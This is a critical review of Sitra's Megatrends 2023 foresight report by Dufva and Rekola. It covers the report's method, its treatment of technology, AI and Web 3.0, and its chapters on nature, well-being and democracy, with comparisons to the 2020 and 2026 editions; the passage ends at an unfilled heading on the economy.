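# Sitra's Megatrends 2023 report by Mikko Dufva and Sanna Rekola

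## How Sitra made the report and what it set out to do

*Megatrends 2023*, by Mikko Dufva and Sanna Rekola, is an 86-page report on long-term change and what it may mean for Finnish society. It covers five themes: nature, people, power, technology and the economy. Sitra, the Finnish Innovation Fund, published it in Finnish in January 2023 and in English on 9 March. The subtitle, *Understanding an era of surprises*, refers above all to the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which both overturned daily life after Sitra published its previous megatrend report in January 2020.

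### Sitra and the two authors

Sitra is a public fund under the authority of the Finnish Parliament. By law, its purpose is to promote stable and balanced development and economic growth in Finland, and to explore the country's options for the future. It receives no tax money from the state budget. According to *A promise for the future* (2026), Sitra's annual report for 2025, its money comes mainly from returns on an endowment originally provided by the Bank of Finland and Parliament, and its investments were worth about €1,040 million at the end of 2025. Members of Parliament from several parties sit on its Supervisory Board, which appoints the board of directors, approves the accounts and reports to Parliament each year. Sitra had an average of 167 employees in 2025.

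Sitra has its own income, so it can look past the next election, which is an advantage for this kind of work. But it also funds experiments, trains decision-makers and promotes reforms, so its staff write about Finland's future while also trying to influence it.

Dufva and Rekola worked at Sitra as futures specialists. Dufva has a doctorate in technology, focused on systemic foresight and how people produce knowledge about the future, and is a docent (a senior academic title) in futures studies at Aalto University. Rekola's stated interests are societal change, how to speed it up, and the values and mindsets behind people's views of the future. Katri Vataja, who directed Sitra's foresight and strategy work, wrote the foreword and was on the editorial team.

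Sitra began publishing lists of megatrends in 2011, before either Dufva or Rekola worked on the series. Kiiski Kataja's *Megatrendit 2016* (2016) was a memo, and another update came in 2017. The next edition, Dufva's *Megatrendit 2020* (2020), describes a gradual move from bare lists to texts that explain the phenomena behind each trend and the links between them. The 2023 edition came three years later, and *Megatrends 2026*, by Dufva, Elina Kiiski-Kataja and Jenna Lähdemäki-Pekkinen, three years after that. Dufva has worked on every edition since 2020, so some of the similarity between those editions may come from him as much as from continuity in the world.

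In an evaluation of its futures work, Sitra (2019) reported that a fairly wide range of organisations had already adopted its megatrend lists for strategy and planning. This finding does not show whether the lists were good guides to change.

### Megatrends, surprises and the Futures Triangle

In their dictionary, Dufva and Rekola define a megatrend, such as the ecological sustainability crisis, as a broad arc of change that consists of several phenomena. They add that people often see megatrends as global and believe they will continue in the same direction. Because this last part describes only what people believe, a megatrend could stall or reverse and still fit the definition. They define a trend more narrowly, as a direction of change that is visible now, such as the growth of remote work.

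Foresight is organised work on possible futures, done to inform present choices. Dufva and Rekola distinguish it from prediction. They argue that nobody could have predicted the exact nature and timing of Russia's invasion, the halt to energy imports or the blowing up of gas pipelines, but that people can anticipate events of that kind and in some cases had done so. This is a fair defence of foresight, but it is hard to disprove, because the more loosely a forecaster describes a class of events, the easier it is to have anticipated one of them.

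The report is organised around the idea of "postnormal times", a term Ziauddin Sardar introduced in a 2010 article in the journal *Futures*. It describes a period of complexity, contradiction and surprise with no return to a former normal. In such a period, crises are symptoms of a deeper transformation rather than passing disturbances, as an older view would have it. Dufva and Rekola admit that the idea may have seemed abstract and theoretical when Sitra used it in January 2020. By 2023 they could point to the pandemic, the war, the food and energy crisis and extreme weather. They also cite a survey, published by the broadcaster Yle in autumn 2022, in which half of Finns said they had changed their world view within two years. The survey is evidence that people felt the world was changing, but not that the early 2020s were more chaotic than, say, the 1940s.

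Dufva justifies studying slow changes in a time of sudden ones by saying that surprises "do not come out of nowhere" and that longer-term changes drive them. Vataja is more careful in her foreword, where she writes that megatrends give no answers about wild cards and black swans, the rare shocks that few people see coming. Both statements can be true, since slow changes may explain why a society is vulnerable without showing which shock will come. In the introduction, though, Dufva and Rekola assert the link between slow changes and surprises without tracing either the pandemic or the war back to a particular megatrend.

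Dufva and Rekola therefore practise what they call "transformative foresight", which aims to influence the future rather than know it. Trying to know the future assumes that one already exists, whereas trying to influence it assumes that action and inaction in the present will shape it. For this aim, a list of trends is not enough. They also need a way to discuss what people want and what stands in their way.

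For this they took the Futures Triangle, a tool of the futurist Sohail Inayatullah for mapping plausible futures by three forces. Take a city that hopes to become carbon-neutral:

- The **push of the present** is change under way now. For the city it includes the phasing out of fossil fuels, which since the invasion has had a geopolitical motive as well as a climate one.
- The **weight of the past** is whatever holds change back. For the city it includes the sites and materials of the buildings that already stand. Habits of thought count as weight too.
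- The **pull of the future** is the set of images, hopeful or fearful, that shape what people do now. For the city it is the picture of carbon-neutral life that residents and planners have in mind.

Dufva and Rekola write that push and weight are based on existing knowledge, while pull is based on what people consider possible. For the weight, their rule of thumb is to look back at least twenty years in order to look ten years ahead. For the pull, Inayatullah lists five archetypal images: continuous technological progress, social collapse, the Gaia myth, globalism and a return to the past. For the push, he stresses quantifiable drivers, while Dufva and Rekola differ slightly by adding the links and tensions between changes. They also warn that people using the tool may be tempted to treat a future that someone has imagined in detail as probable, or as already achieved.

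Every theme chapter goes through the triangle in the same order, from push to weight to pull, and includes a list of trends, a few statistics and an interview.

### From spring 2022 to January 2023

Work on the report started in late spring 2022 with setting its aims. Dufva and Rekola wanted to give a big picture of change and to help readers understand its effects, its interdependencies and people's differing attitudes to it. They also wanted to move public debate from "preparedness and preservation" towards reform and regeneration, and to inspire people to act. The last two aims are persuasive. They gave the report a direction that a plain list of megatrends lacks, but they may also have made it harder to include good arguments for leaving something as it is.

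Dufva and Rekola then reviewed several dozen trend reports. They list nineteen general sources, including publications of the US National Intelligence Council, the European Commission, the World Health Organization, Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures and the consultancy Accenture. This gave a small Finnish team breadth with little effort and guarded it against its own blind spots. It also made the report dependent on other trend reports, which tend to reach the same conclusions about current change, as Dufva and Rekola note. That agreement would be strong evidence if the reports were independent of one another, but people who compile trend reports read other trend reports, as Sitra's team did, so errors can spread from one to the next. The list is also lopsided. Apart from global bodies, its publishers are based in Europe, North America, Australia, Singapore and Dubai, with none in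 Africa or Latin America.

Dufva and Rekola then sorted the changes under five headings: political, economic, social, technological and environmental. This common scheme is called PESTE, and they valued it as a way to avoid focusing on a single theme, such as technology. But the headings match the report's five chapters almost one to one, and sorting changes under five headings is likely to produce five themes. In the 2026 edition, Sitra combined technology and the economy, which left four headings.

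In September Sitra's staff met for three workshops. They used the triangle to work mainly on the pull of the future and the weight of the past, and they looked for links between changes. The workshops filled a gap left by the trend reports, which had given a good overview of current change but only some insight into obstacles and images of the future. The main weakness of the process is arguably that the parts that depend most on judgement came from the narrowest group, the employees of one organisation with one declared vision.

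A first draft followed in October and went to everyone at Sitra for comment. Later editing focused on clarity. Dufva and Rekola describe no outside review at this stage. Staff comments can catch factual slips and jargon, and specialists can correct what generalists have written about their field, but colleagues are less likely to question premises they share.

Dufva and Rekola looked for a way to include other voices. During the autumn they considered profiles built on survey data, fictional personas, stories from different points of view, and interviews. They settled on one interview for each of the five themes, which the freelance journalist Tuomo Tamminen conducted and wrote up. The interviews put real people into an abstract text, beginning with a farmer who had to restore compacted soil. But Dufva and Rekola chose the interviewees as "agents of change or insightful thinkers", people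 who were already trying to influence a megatrend. Someone who had lost a job to a megatrend, or who wanted it stopped, would have challenged the report more. Sitra planned to ask Finns in general about the trends in its Futures Barometer survey, but the survey was due in spring 2023, too late to affect the text.

### What changed in the method after 2020

Dufva was the sole author of the 2020 edition, with help from colleagues. He went through about twenty trend reports in the spring and summer of 2019 and took some of his material from workshops inside Sitra, much as in 2022. The clearest difference is that the 2020 edition also used a survey open to anyone, which asked for three changes, three uncertainties and three tensions and drew 144 responses. Dufva says the responses confirmed the choices already made and influenced wording and emphasis. A sample of 144 volunteers cannot represent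 the Finnish population, and a survey that mostly confirms its author's choices is a weak test of them. But it let outsiders object before publication, and Dufva and Rekola describe nothing similar for 2023.

The frameworks also changed. In 2020 Dufva sorted changes with PESTEC, which adds culture to the five PESTE headings. He used a "three horizons" model to follow society from the present through a period of upheaval to a different future. He also borrowed a form of dialectics in which two developments meet, and one may absorb the other, the two may combine into something new, or they may remain in tension.

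Dufva structured the 2020 edition around those tensions. For example, the tension between the urgency of ecological reconstruction (society's shift away from fossil fuels and overconsumption) and the growth of networked power raised the question of whether to make decisions centrally or with broad participation. Three "metatrends" ran across all the megatrends: the arrival of postnormal times, the growing role of emotion, and a condition he called "together apart", in which people are more connected but lonelier. He compared the megatrends to the characters in a play and the metatrends to the orchestra.

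Megatrends 2023 takes postnormal times as its starting point, where earlier they had been a metatrend, and frames each chapter with the triangle instead of tensions. Dufva and Rekola still discuss tensions, in which both sides may be right, but calling something an obstacle assumes that only one side is.

The themes kept their places while their titles changed. The English titles for 2020 below come from Solovjew-Wartiovaara (2019), in *Here they are*.

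| Theme | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Ecological reconstruction is a matter of urgency | Nature's carrying capacity eroding |
| People | The population is ageing and becoming increasingly diverse | Growing well-being challenges |
| Power | Relational power is strengthening | The battle for democracy intensifies |
| Technology | Technology is becoming embedded in everything | Competition for digital power gears up |
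| Economy | The economy is seeking direction | Economic foundations are cracking |

### How objective can a megatrend report be?

Dufva and Rekola acknowledge in their introduction that "there is no such thing as a fully objective trend report", because writers take a stance as soon as they choose a subject, frame it and put it into words. In the appendix they add that megatrends "do not actually exist as such". They treat a megatrend as a framework for interpreting past and current change. The changes themselves are real, such as the build-up of carbon dioxide in the air and the ageing of populations, but the analyst groups them and names the group, and any grouping will hide some exceptions. The regrouping of 2026 supports their view, since no fact about the world required Sitra to count five megatrends in one edition and four in another.

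This second concession comes on page 83. Sitra's news release, also titled *Megatrends 2023* (2023), was firmer. It presented the megatrends as "the trends we cannot ignore" and said they "have not gone away". Someone who read only the release would not guess that Dufva and Rekola regard megatrends as an interpretation, though its wording can be read as shorthand for the underlying changes.

Dufva and Rekola respond to the charge of bias by stating their own position. They start from Sitra's vision at the time, which was that Finland will prosper by building a fair, sustainable and inspiring future in which people thrive within the planet's carrying capacity. They name the priorities that follow from it, including ecological reconstruction, economic renewal and wider participation. This openness is useful because readers who know which future Sitra wants can discount the enthusiasm for it.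 Readers can also check many of the statements about current change, such as the figures for warming, against the sources.

The obstacles are harder to check. Dufva and Rekola say that what counts as an obstacle depends on the future one wants, and that they identify obstacles from the standpoint of Sitra's vision. The vision therefore determines which facts go under "weight of the past". For example, their chapter on nature uses the Finnish Expert Panel for Sustainable Development's phrase "the illusion of inconvenience" for the belief that the necessary change is harder than it is. Some people hold that belief because the change would be hard on them, so in their case it is not an illusion. The report still treats their objection as something that holds Finland back.

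Dufva and Rekola identify obstacles in light of Sitra's own vision of the future, but they soften this bias in two ways. They note that the past also contains things to build on, and their sections on the pull of the future describe images that compete with Sitra's, from technological rescue to collapse. However, they don't list the obstacles to those rival futures. Someone who trusted technology to solve the climate problem might list slow permits or public distrust of geoengineering, and might also count calls for lower consumption as an obstacle. Setting two or three such lists side by side would have shown readers how much the obstacles depend on which future someone wants. Dufva and Rekola don't hide their bias, since they state Sitra's vision openly, but it still shapes their analysis.

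Sitra adopted a new strategy in 2024 and says its mission is now to promote well-being and accelerate economic growth within the limits of nature's carrying capacity. Under the method used for the 2023 report, a new emphasis like this could change the list of obstacles even if nothing in Finland had changed.

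## Technology, AI and the competition for digital power

In the technology chapter, Sitra says it wants a decentralised and fair digital world. Dufva and Rekola complain that people notice how fast technology develops but pay less attention to who decides its direction. They want readers to ask which technologies will come into use and on what terms, who draws up the vision behind them, whose interests that vision serves and who has a place in it. They call this a question of "power over the future".

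Megatrends 2023 defines digital power as the ability to connect data from different sources and so map and anticipate how people, ideas and networks move and interact. This definition ties power to data, but a company can also be powerful because it makes chips that nobody else can make or owns computers that others must rent. Dufva and Rekola discuss chips, but as a matter of geopolitics.

Dufva and Rekola approach the question of interests from a European position. They see a risk that the values that shape the future will conflict with European ones, and another that Europe will miss the benefits of new technology, for example in well-being and sustainable production. They never list the European values, though the individual's right to control personal data is clearly among them.

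### Data collection and the companies that set the rules

The push of the present is the spread of data collection into daily life. Sensors track traffic, air quality and the condition of appliances, and smart speakers pick up what people say at home. According to figures from the software company Domo cited in the chapter, users uploaded 48 hours of video to YouTube every minute in 2013 and 500 hours in 2022.

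Dufva and Rekola argue that a handful of multinational companies in effect decide the rules of the digital environment, where people spend much of the day, because nobody thought the ground rules through in advance. They concede that nobody could have imagined all the effects. The same companies want to move more of life into the metaverse, a network of connected virtual worlds. Dufva and Rekola call the data economy unfair because so few firms have power over individuals' data.

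Dufva and Rekola then suggest that the big breakthrough may be that these gatekeepers weaken. Smart grids and renewable energy may spread power production among many small producers, and gene editing has become cheap enough for amateurs. Web 3.0, a proposed decentralised and largely blockchain-based internet, could challenge both the technology giants and the financial industry. Falling costs had already made the energy and biotechnology examples real. But in the case of Web 3.0, they give no sign that the giants were losing users or revenue, and their other evidence about the internet points towards concentration. By the logic of the Futures Triangle, Web 3.0 belonged among the hopes for the future, where they also discuss it at length.

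### Skills, energy and chips

The first issue under "the weight of the past" is skills. Dufva and Rekola think technical training is too narrow and call for digital Bildung, the ethical, intellectual and social understanding people need to act well in digital settings. It enables people to recognise misinformation, understand roughly how algorithms work and protect their own rights. Decentralised systems make this understanding more urgent, because without an intermediary such as a bank or platform, there may be nobody to reverse a mistaken payment.

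Energy and materials come next. The chapter reproduces these estimates from the International Energy Agency (a zettabyte, or ZB, is a trillion gigabytes):

| | 2015 | 2021 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users | 3 billion | 4.9 billion | 60% |
| Internet traffic | 0.6 ZB | 3.4 ZB | 440% |
| Energy use of data centres | 200 TWh | 220–320 TWh | 10–60% |
| Energy use of transmission networks | 220 TWh | 260–340 TWh | 20–60% |
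| Energy use of cryptocurrency mining | 4 TWh | 100–140 TWh | 2,300–3,300% |

Traffic grew more than fivefold while data centres used at most 60% more energy, so efficiency gains offset most of the growth. Cryptocurrency mining was the exception. It took between 13% and 23% of the energy in the table, although Dufva and Rekola describe energy-hungry cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin as only a small part of a bigger picture. Its share would be lower if the table also counted phones and computers. Still, mining was the fastest-growing user of energy in the chapter, and it is an application of the technology on which the chapter's preferred future depends.

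Blockchains can use less energy by changing how they check transactions. Under proof-of-work, computers compete to solve puzzles, which takes a lot of electricity. Under proof-of-stake, the system chooses validators from people who have pledged some of their own currency as a deposit. Dufva and Rekola write that proof-of-stake cuts a blockchain's energy use to about that of normal web browsing. Ethereum, which they call the largest and best-known blockchain, switched to it in September 2022, but Bitcoin did not.

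US and Chinese companies largely dominate the market for devices and components such as semiconductors, and for the related patents and data rights. Europe's dependence on them limits its "strategic autonomy", the ability to keep operating when geopolitical tensions rise. Dufva and Rekola also see Europe's own regulation as a hindrance, since it was fragmented and had fallen far behind the data economy.

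### Web 3.0, data collectives and EU rules

Dufva and Rekola sum up the next digital transformation as weaker gatekeepers, more open interfaces and a more even balance of power. The argument for Web 3.0 starts with the blockchain, a ledger that its users validate together, so no single operator controls it. Each block contains a short code calculated from the block before it, which makes later tampering practically impossible. (The report's English dictionary mistakenly calls this code a "hashtag" instead of a "hash".) Smart contracts are programs that run on the ledger and carry out exchanges automatically under rules set in advance. A community that writes its rules into smart contracts becomes a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which can hold resources and make decisions without ordinary management. Non-fungible tokens (NFTs) record who owns a digital item. Common interfaces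 would let people move their data between services.

Dufva and Rekola compare DAOs to co-operatives, but the comparison is weak on voting. In a typical co-operative each member has one vote, whereas a DAO's tokens can carry decision-making power and people can buy them. Unless a DAO's rules prevent it, a rich member can buy more votes, and power can become concentrated again.

They also write that blockchains could bring financial services to the almost two billion people who lack them, but the World Economic Forum article they cite for this has 1.1 billion in its title. They acknowledge that criminals use cryptocurrencies too, and that a technically proficient minority is deciding how the decentralised world will look. A small group therefore still set the direction, though a different one, so Web 3.0 had not yet changed the answer to their central question.

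Dufva and Rekola therefore add two remedies that do not depend on blockchains. A data collective is a group of users who negotiate together over how a service may use their data, much as a trade union negotiates over pay. A single user has practically no way to bargain over terms of use, but a service might listen to a million users. The report gives no example of a collective that had won better terms.

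The other remedy is EU law. The EU was drafting rules to make digital services safer and give people more control over their data. Foreign companies have to comply to operate in the EU's internal market, so the rules can have effects well beyond Europe. The US and China were drafting competing rules.

It is hard to see how the legal remedy fits with Web 3.0. Dufva and Rekola write on their blockchain trend card that decentralised services can "operate independently of government and local regulation", but a regulator has nobody to fine if a service has no operator. They touch on this problem only in the dictionary, where they mention that Finland was considering whether DAOs should count as legal persons. The chapter would have been stronger if they had said whether the legal remedy or decentralisation should take priority when the two conflict.

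### What the report says about AI and automation

Megatrends 2023 discusses AI in scattered passages, mostly a sentence or two long. Dufva and Rekola write that AI already turns collected data into usable information for traffic management, maintenance schedules and search recommendations. In all three uses, software finds patterns in data and a person or machine acts on them.

One of the chapter's 14 trends is "AI applications permeate society". Its examples are self-driving cars, devices that people talk to and customised recommendations. Dufva and Rekola observe that people are handing more decisions to algorithms, which raises questions about data collection, transparency (whether someone can find out why a system turned them down) and accountability (who answers for a mistake). They add that people need to understand the biases in the data. A system that learns from past hiring decisions,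 for example, can repeat the prejudices of the people who made them. These concerns are sound, but the description of the trend gives no case in which an algorithm harmed anyone and no estimate of how many decisions algorithms make.

The report has even less on work. In the chapter on people, Dufva and Rekola discuss mismatches in the labour market and write that many jobs disappear from affluent societies through automation or outsourcing to countries with cheap labour. They do not separate the two causes or say which jobs are at risk. In the chapter on power, they warn that AI-driven systems can erode democracy and civic participation. They mention surveillance based on facial recognition and data mining, and citizen scoring, in which a government rates people by their behaviour.

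The sharpest remark about who gains from AI comes from an interviewee, Mikael Rinnetmäki, an entrepreneur with type 1 diabetes. He combined data from his smartwatch and phone to understand why his blood sugar fluctuated, then built a company, Sensotrend, on the idea. He expects the next industrial revolution to be one of data and AI, which could free people for more creative work, but he sees a big risk that it will have few winners and many losers. He also thinks Nordic welfare states are too protective and should give people easier access to their own health data. That would benefit his business, but his experience as a patient also supports it. Dufva and Rekola's own trend on technology and inequality is narrower and covers who has the skills and devices to use digital services.

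The report discusses very advanced AI only in a passage on the singularity, the idea that technology will develop so fast that humans cannot keep up and societies change radically. According to Dufva and Rekola, this vision usually includes an all-powerful AI far beyond human intelligence. They present it as one of several images of the future, alongside a world of abundance, in which technology solves every current problem, and dataism, which treats societies as systems for processing data and may accept the end of privacy. They do not say how likely any of these is, which is consistent with the triangle but does not help readers judge whether to prepare for very capable AI or dismiss it as science fiction.

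### Blockchains ahead of AI

The chapter's account of a desirable future spends several paragraphs on blockchains and what people can build with them, and gives AI no comparable role. The dictionary at the end of the report has a similar emphasis. Seven of its 26 entries explain Web 3.0 and related ideas (blockchain, token, NFT, DAO, smart contract and metaverse), while AI has no entry and appears only as one of the fields that synthetic biology combines. The dictionary is weaker evidence, though, because it is meant for unfamiliar words, and in early 2023 more readers would have needed "DAO" explained than "AI". The report never mentions generative AI, which produces text or images, or the language models behind chatbots.

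Sitra's other work probably explains some of this. Six of the chapter's 17 listed sources are Sitra's own publications, on subjects such as the data economy, digital power and the metaverse. One is an introduction to Web 3.0 from March 2022.

The 2020 edition had ranked the technologies in the opposite order. In *Megatrend 4*, the web version of that edition's technology chapter, Dufva wrote that growing use of AI would bring the most significant technological changes in the short term, and that AI would spread throughout society as the internet had. He placed services built on blockchains in the longer term. He also wrote that more data, more connections between systems, more computing capacity and better algorithms were driving AI. The 2023 chapter does not explain what is driving it.

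Much else carried over. The AI trend kept its title and most of its content, including the worries about transparency, responsibility and distorted data. Trends on health technology, synthetic biology, renewable energy and the need to understand technology returned with small changes, though the total number of technology trends rose from seven to 14. Dufva had already asked the central question of whether corporations, governments, people or all of them together should decide on technology, and had described a fight over the internet and AI.

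In 2020 that question was one of four tensions. Dufva and Rekola put it in the title in 2023, which made their account of who holds power clearer and let them offer remedies that a government or a group of users could try. But they also treated technology mainly as a contest between data giants and their challengers. Web 3.0 fit this view because its supporters promised to break up the giants' power, while AI fit it less well because the giants were among its main developers.

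### The October draft and ChatGPT

Dufva and Rekola wrote their first draft in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, on 30 November, and the report came out in Finnish on 2 January 2023. The text was already drafted and still had to go through layout and printing, so it is understandable that the report leaves ChatGPT out. The English version followed in March, three months after ChatGPT's release, but translators do not normally rewrite chapters.

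The report can also be defended in principle, because megatrends, as Vataja writes in the foreword, are not meant to surprise the reader. On this view the report needed to get only the direction right, and it did, since AI applications have permeated society. The defence covers the failure to predict when ChatGPT would be released and how quickly people would adopt it, which hardly anyone foresaw.

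It works less well for language models in general. Dufva and Rekola argue that longer-term changes drive surprises, and in this case the longer-term change was already visible. OpenAI had released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and image generators reached the public during 2022. Dufva had listed "conversational robots" among the coming uses of AI in the 2020 edition. The chapter also drew on recent news, since its sources include a mid-September 2022 article on Ethereum's switch to proof-of-stake, published only weeks before the first draft.

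The defence that a megatrend report should stick to slow, well-established changes also doesn't explain why the chapter centres on Web 3.0, a decentralised internet that few people used. Dufva and Rekola were willing to emphasise an emerging technology, and they chose the one that Dufva had ranked lower three years earlier.

Sitra has since moved some way from the foreword's position. It added wild cards to both the review and the card deck in the 2026 edition, which makes it harder to argue that a megatrends review should leave surprises to others.

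### AI in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition no longer uses the triangle. Sitra now examines each theme through the boundary conditions within which people will build the future, the changes of the past ten years and the opportunities of the next ten. The four themes are a society in which people live longer, democracy in a new world order, adaptation to the environmental crisis, and technology and the economy. AI was previously one of 14 trends and is now the subject of a theme's headline, "Artificial intelligence is transforming the foundations of society".

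Sitra stresses how AI is changing what it calls knowledge institutions. Its summary of the theme, *Artificial intelligence is transforming the foundations of society*, lists research, education, decision-making and information processes among them. A society uses these to find out what is true and act on it, so the concern goes well beyond the 2023 concerns about biased data and opaque algorithms. Sitra (2026), in its report to Parliament on the previous year, also wrote that AI had shaken up daily life in workplaces and schools.

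Finland's economic situation had also changed. Sitra describes an economy that has not grown and public finances in crisis, and presents applied AI as a way to raise productivity and gain a competitive advantage. It also sees a strategic opportunity in combining several disruptive technologies. Sitra admits that Finland has not been at the forefront of AI development, but thinks the country could lead in responsible use because Finns trust one another and their institutions and have long experience of digital services. Trust should make adoption easier, but it is less clear that trust makes adoption more responsible, because people who trust a system may also check it less.

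The three editions differ in how they treat AI's energy use. In 2020 Dufva cited an estimate that training a single AI algorithm could take as much as 600 MWh. In 2023 the passage on energy named Bitcoin and everyday digital services but not AI. In 2026 Sitra warns again that AI applications consume vast amounts of energy and resources.

The central question in 2023 was who decides the direction of technology, whereas in 2026 Sitra calls it essential to ask how people learn to use AI and how AI will shape society. These questions are more practical for a small country that buys much of its technology from abroad, but they leave out who owns the technology. The older concern remains in part, because geoeconomics, the use of economic ties for political ends, is one of the theme's boundary conditions.

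Sitra's summaries of the 2026 edition do not mention Web 3.0 or blockchains. The omission is evidence about Sitra's priorities, not about how many people use blockchains, but Sitra would surely have mentioned a decentralised internet if it still expected one to unseat the technology giants.

The expectation about EU rules has held up better. Dufva and Rekola were right that the EU would keep legislating, although their chapter on digital rules never mentions the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, but in 2026 it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties remain law, but they cannot produce the fairer market that Dufva and Rekola hoped for until they apply.

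## Nature, people, democracy and the economy

Dufva and Rekola put nature, rather than technology, at the centre of their report. In their closing picture of a better Finland, every other theme serves ecological reconstruction. People adopt sustainable lifestyles, politicians think generations ahead, digital technology supports the green transition, and the economy becomes circular, keeping materials in use instead of turning them into waste. They put nature first because everything else depends on it. Functioning ecosystems provide food, clean water, breathable air and many of the raw materials for houses and medicines. This dependence means that Finland cannot neglect nature for long, but it does not determine how much Finland should spend on nature this year instead of on hospitals or defence.

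### The ecological crisis and the cost of change

Dufva and Rekola's main claim about nature is that the crisis has already arrived. When they wrote, the climate had warmed by more than 1°C globally and more than 2°C in Finland since the late nineteenth century, and species were dying out 100 to 1,000 times faster than over the past several million years. They also apply carrying capacity, the load nature can bear without lasting damage, to individual places. If a district loses its pollinators, its farmers suffer even if pollinators are multiplying elsewhere.

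The 2023 edition projects about 3°C of warming this century, down from the 3–4°C Dufva gave in 2020. Its chart, which draws on the UN's Emissions Gap Report 2022, shows 2.8°C under current policies and 2.4°C if countries carry out all the measures they have reported. The theme's title, however, changed from a call to rebuild to a statement that nature is eroding. Both editions warn that the world could run out of fertile soil in 60 years, although the 2020 estimate would leave only 57 years by 2023.

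The main obstacle in this chapter is the "illusion of inconvenience", and the carbon footprint is the best test of whether change really is easier than people think. According to Dufva and Rekola, the average Finn causes 10 tonnes of emissions a year and would have to reach about three tonnes by 2030 to be in line with 1.5°C of warming. They call this 70% cut "completely feasible", but it means cutting emissions by roughly 14% every year for about eight years, and they offer little evidence that people can do it. They note that more than a million users have taken Sitra's online lifestyle test, which suggests interest but doesn't show that those users lowered their emissions.

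The footprint figure cannot be used to measure progress either, because the 2020 and 2023 editions both took it, 10 tonnes, from the same 2019 Sitra study. The target for 2030 rose from 2.5 tonnes in Dufva's 2020 edition to three in the 2023 edition, which does not explain the change.

Dufva and Rekola are more convincing when they write about structures that push people towards unsustainable choices. The farmer they interviewed, Juuso Joona, points out that Finnish farm subsidies mostly pay by area and do not reward good yields or fertile soil. He restored his compacted fields anyway, after studying agronomy, but a neighbour who did the same would get little support. A different subsidy might change that in a way that better information would not.

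The preferred future, ecological reconstruction, comes from the Finnish research unit BIOS. It covers energy, transport, construction and food, and also care services, education and government, because a welfare state built on fossil fuels has to work without them. Dufva and Rekola see signs that the reconstruction has begun. Renewable energy has overtaken fossil fuels in Finland's total energy mix, and Finns are eating less red meat. But in 2020 Dufva cautioned that renewable energy worldwide was growing only about fast enough to cover the growth in energy use.

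The biggest change since 2020 is how the report treats people who disagree. In 2020 Dufva described a tension between activists and people who play down environmental problems, and cited a 2019 survey for the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat in which almost half of Finns suspected that talk about the climate was exaggerated. In 2023 one side of that tension, playing down the problems, became a trend called "wilful indifference". Some people surely are indifferent on purpose, but if the doubters are anywhere near half the population, Finland cannot carry out ecological reconstruction without many of them, and the label is no help in winning them over.

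### From population to well-being

The 2020 theme was that Finns were becoming older, more varied in background and more inclined to sort one another into tribes. In 2023 Dufva and Rekola focus on Finns' well-being. The working-age population shrank by more than 130,000 between 2010 and 2020, and they cite a projection that it will shrink by another 76,000 over the next 20 years, so the steepest fall is over, though the cost of care for older people keeps growing. They give more weight than before to mental health problems, which are the reason for more than half of Finland's disability pensions. Such figures can also rise because more people seek help, and in 2022 Finland topped the World Happiness Report for the fifth year running. In their view, the main obstacle is an individualism that makes health a matter of personal effort. They would rather have society prevent illness by reducing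 poverty, loneliness and discrimination, and treat the spending as an investment. The well-being theme lasted one edition, and in 2026 Sitra returned to demographics under the heading "Towards a society of longevity" and called for active ageing and fairness between generations.

### Democracy and the return of centralised power

The chapter on power begins with shocks to the Finnish state. The government declared a state of emergency during the pandemic, and Finland applied to join NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine. China was also openly trying to become the world's leading superpower. Dufva and Rekola describe these events as a contest between social systems as well as between countries, and they think democracy is losing ground. They cite the Democracy Report 2022 by V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, according to which the share of the world's people living under autocracies rose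 from 49% in 2011 to 70% in 2021.

Much of that jump is due to V-Dem reclassifying India, which has almost 18% of the world's population, from a democracy to an "electoral autocracy". Electoral autocracies hold elections but lack the freedoms that would make them democratic. Democracy did decline in many places during the decade. But the figure counts people by their country's category, so reclassifying a very large country changes the total far more than it reflects changes in most people's lives.

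Dufva and Rekola then ask how well democracies cope with crises. They write that autocrats can decide quickly, but democracies can replace their leaders and get a truer picture of events, because officials have less reason to distort statistics and citizens are less afraid to speak. In pandemics, they write, trust in decision-makers matters more than the type of government. Much of the chapter's argument therefore depends on trust, but its evidence for Finland is confusing. In the caption to a 2022 survey, Dufva and Rekola write that the public and decision-makers do not trust each other, yet in their list of trends they describe trust in Finland as relatively high and strengthened by the recent crises. The two statements may refer to different questions, but the chapter doesn't explain whether they do.

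Disinformation makes trust harder to keep. Social media algorithms favour outrage, and many campaigns aim mainly to cause confusion and discord. As Dufva explained in 2020, a manipulator can succeed without anyone believing a false story, simply by making people doubt everything they read.

Dufva and Rekola argue that a lack of societal imagination holds reform back. Politicians defend what exists or react to threats, and rarely look past the next election. Rich countries hoarded vaccines during the pandemic, although wide global coverage was the best protection against new variants. Dufva and Rekola propose wider participation through citizens' panels, digital platforms and participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. Finns say they would take part more if it were easier. But they want digital platforms, while decision-makers prefer to meet people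 face to face and doubt the public's ability to discuss complex matters.

Participation could help reduce distrust at home if, as Dufva and Rekola require, the results affect real decisions. In 2020 Dufva was more sceptical, noting that a significant share of people oppose a bigger role for citizens and that the new methods had not yet changed the basic nature of political systems. Participation also does little about Russia or China. To deal with them, Dufva and Rekola hope for a fair, rules-based world order and imagine stronger global institutions, but these would need the agreement of governments they describe as increasingly selfish.

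Sitra changed its mind about power. Its 2020 megatrend was that relational, or networked, power was getting stronger. Solovjew-Wartiovaara wrote in English that the world was becoming "poly-nodal", with companies, regions and transnational organisations holding power as well as states. Dufva measured an actor's power by its connections, whether in trade, technology, culture or military force, and thought that dividing the world into great powers and blocs was no longer enough to understand its future. Three years later, Dufva and Rekola wrote in their introduction that centralised power had gained on networked power. They gave this change one sentence, and their chapter on power doesn't mention the 2020 megatrend.

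The chapter does contain material that could explain the reversal. The pandemic led governments to restrict rights they would normally leave alone, and the war made armies and spheres of influence important again. Countries also began to cut connections that were supposed to give them power, because depending on China for goods or on Russia for gas had turned out to be dangerous. A connection gives power to whichever side would lose less by breaking it. Dufva partly saw this in 2020, when he described trade wars as a test of who would lose more from ending co-operation. His account of how networks work has therefore lasted better than his view that they were prevailing. The reversal also applies more to states than to companies, since the technology giants described in the previous chapter are as networked as ever.

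In 2026 Sitra restated the theme as a changing world order that "tests the strength of democracy", and asked how committed Finns are to defending and renewing it.

### Growth, consumption and a regenerative economy

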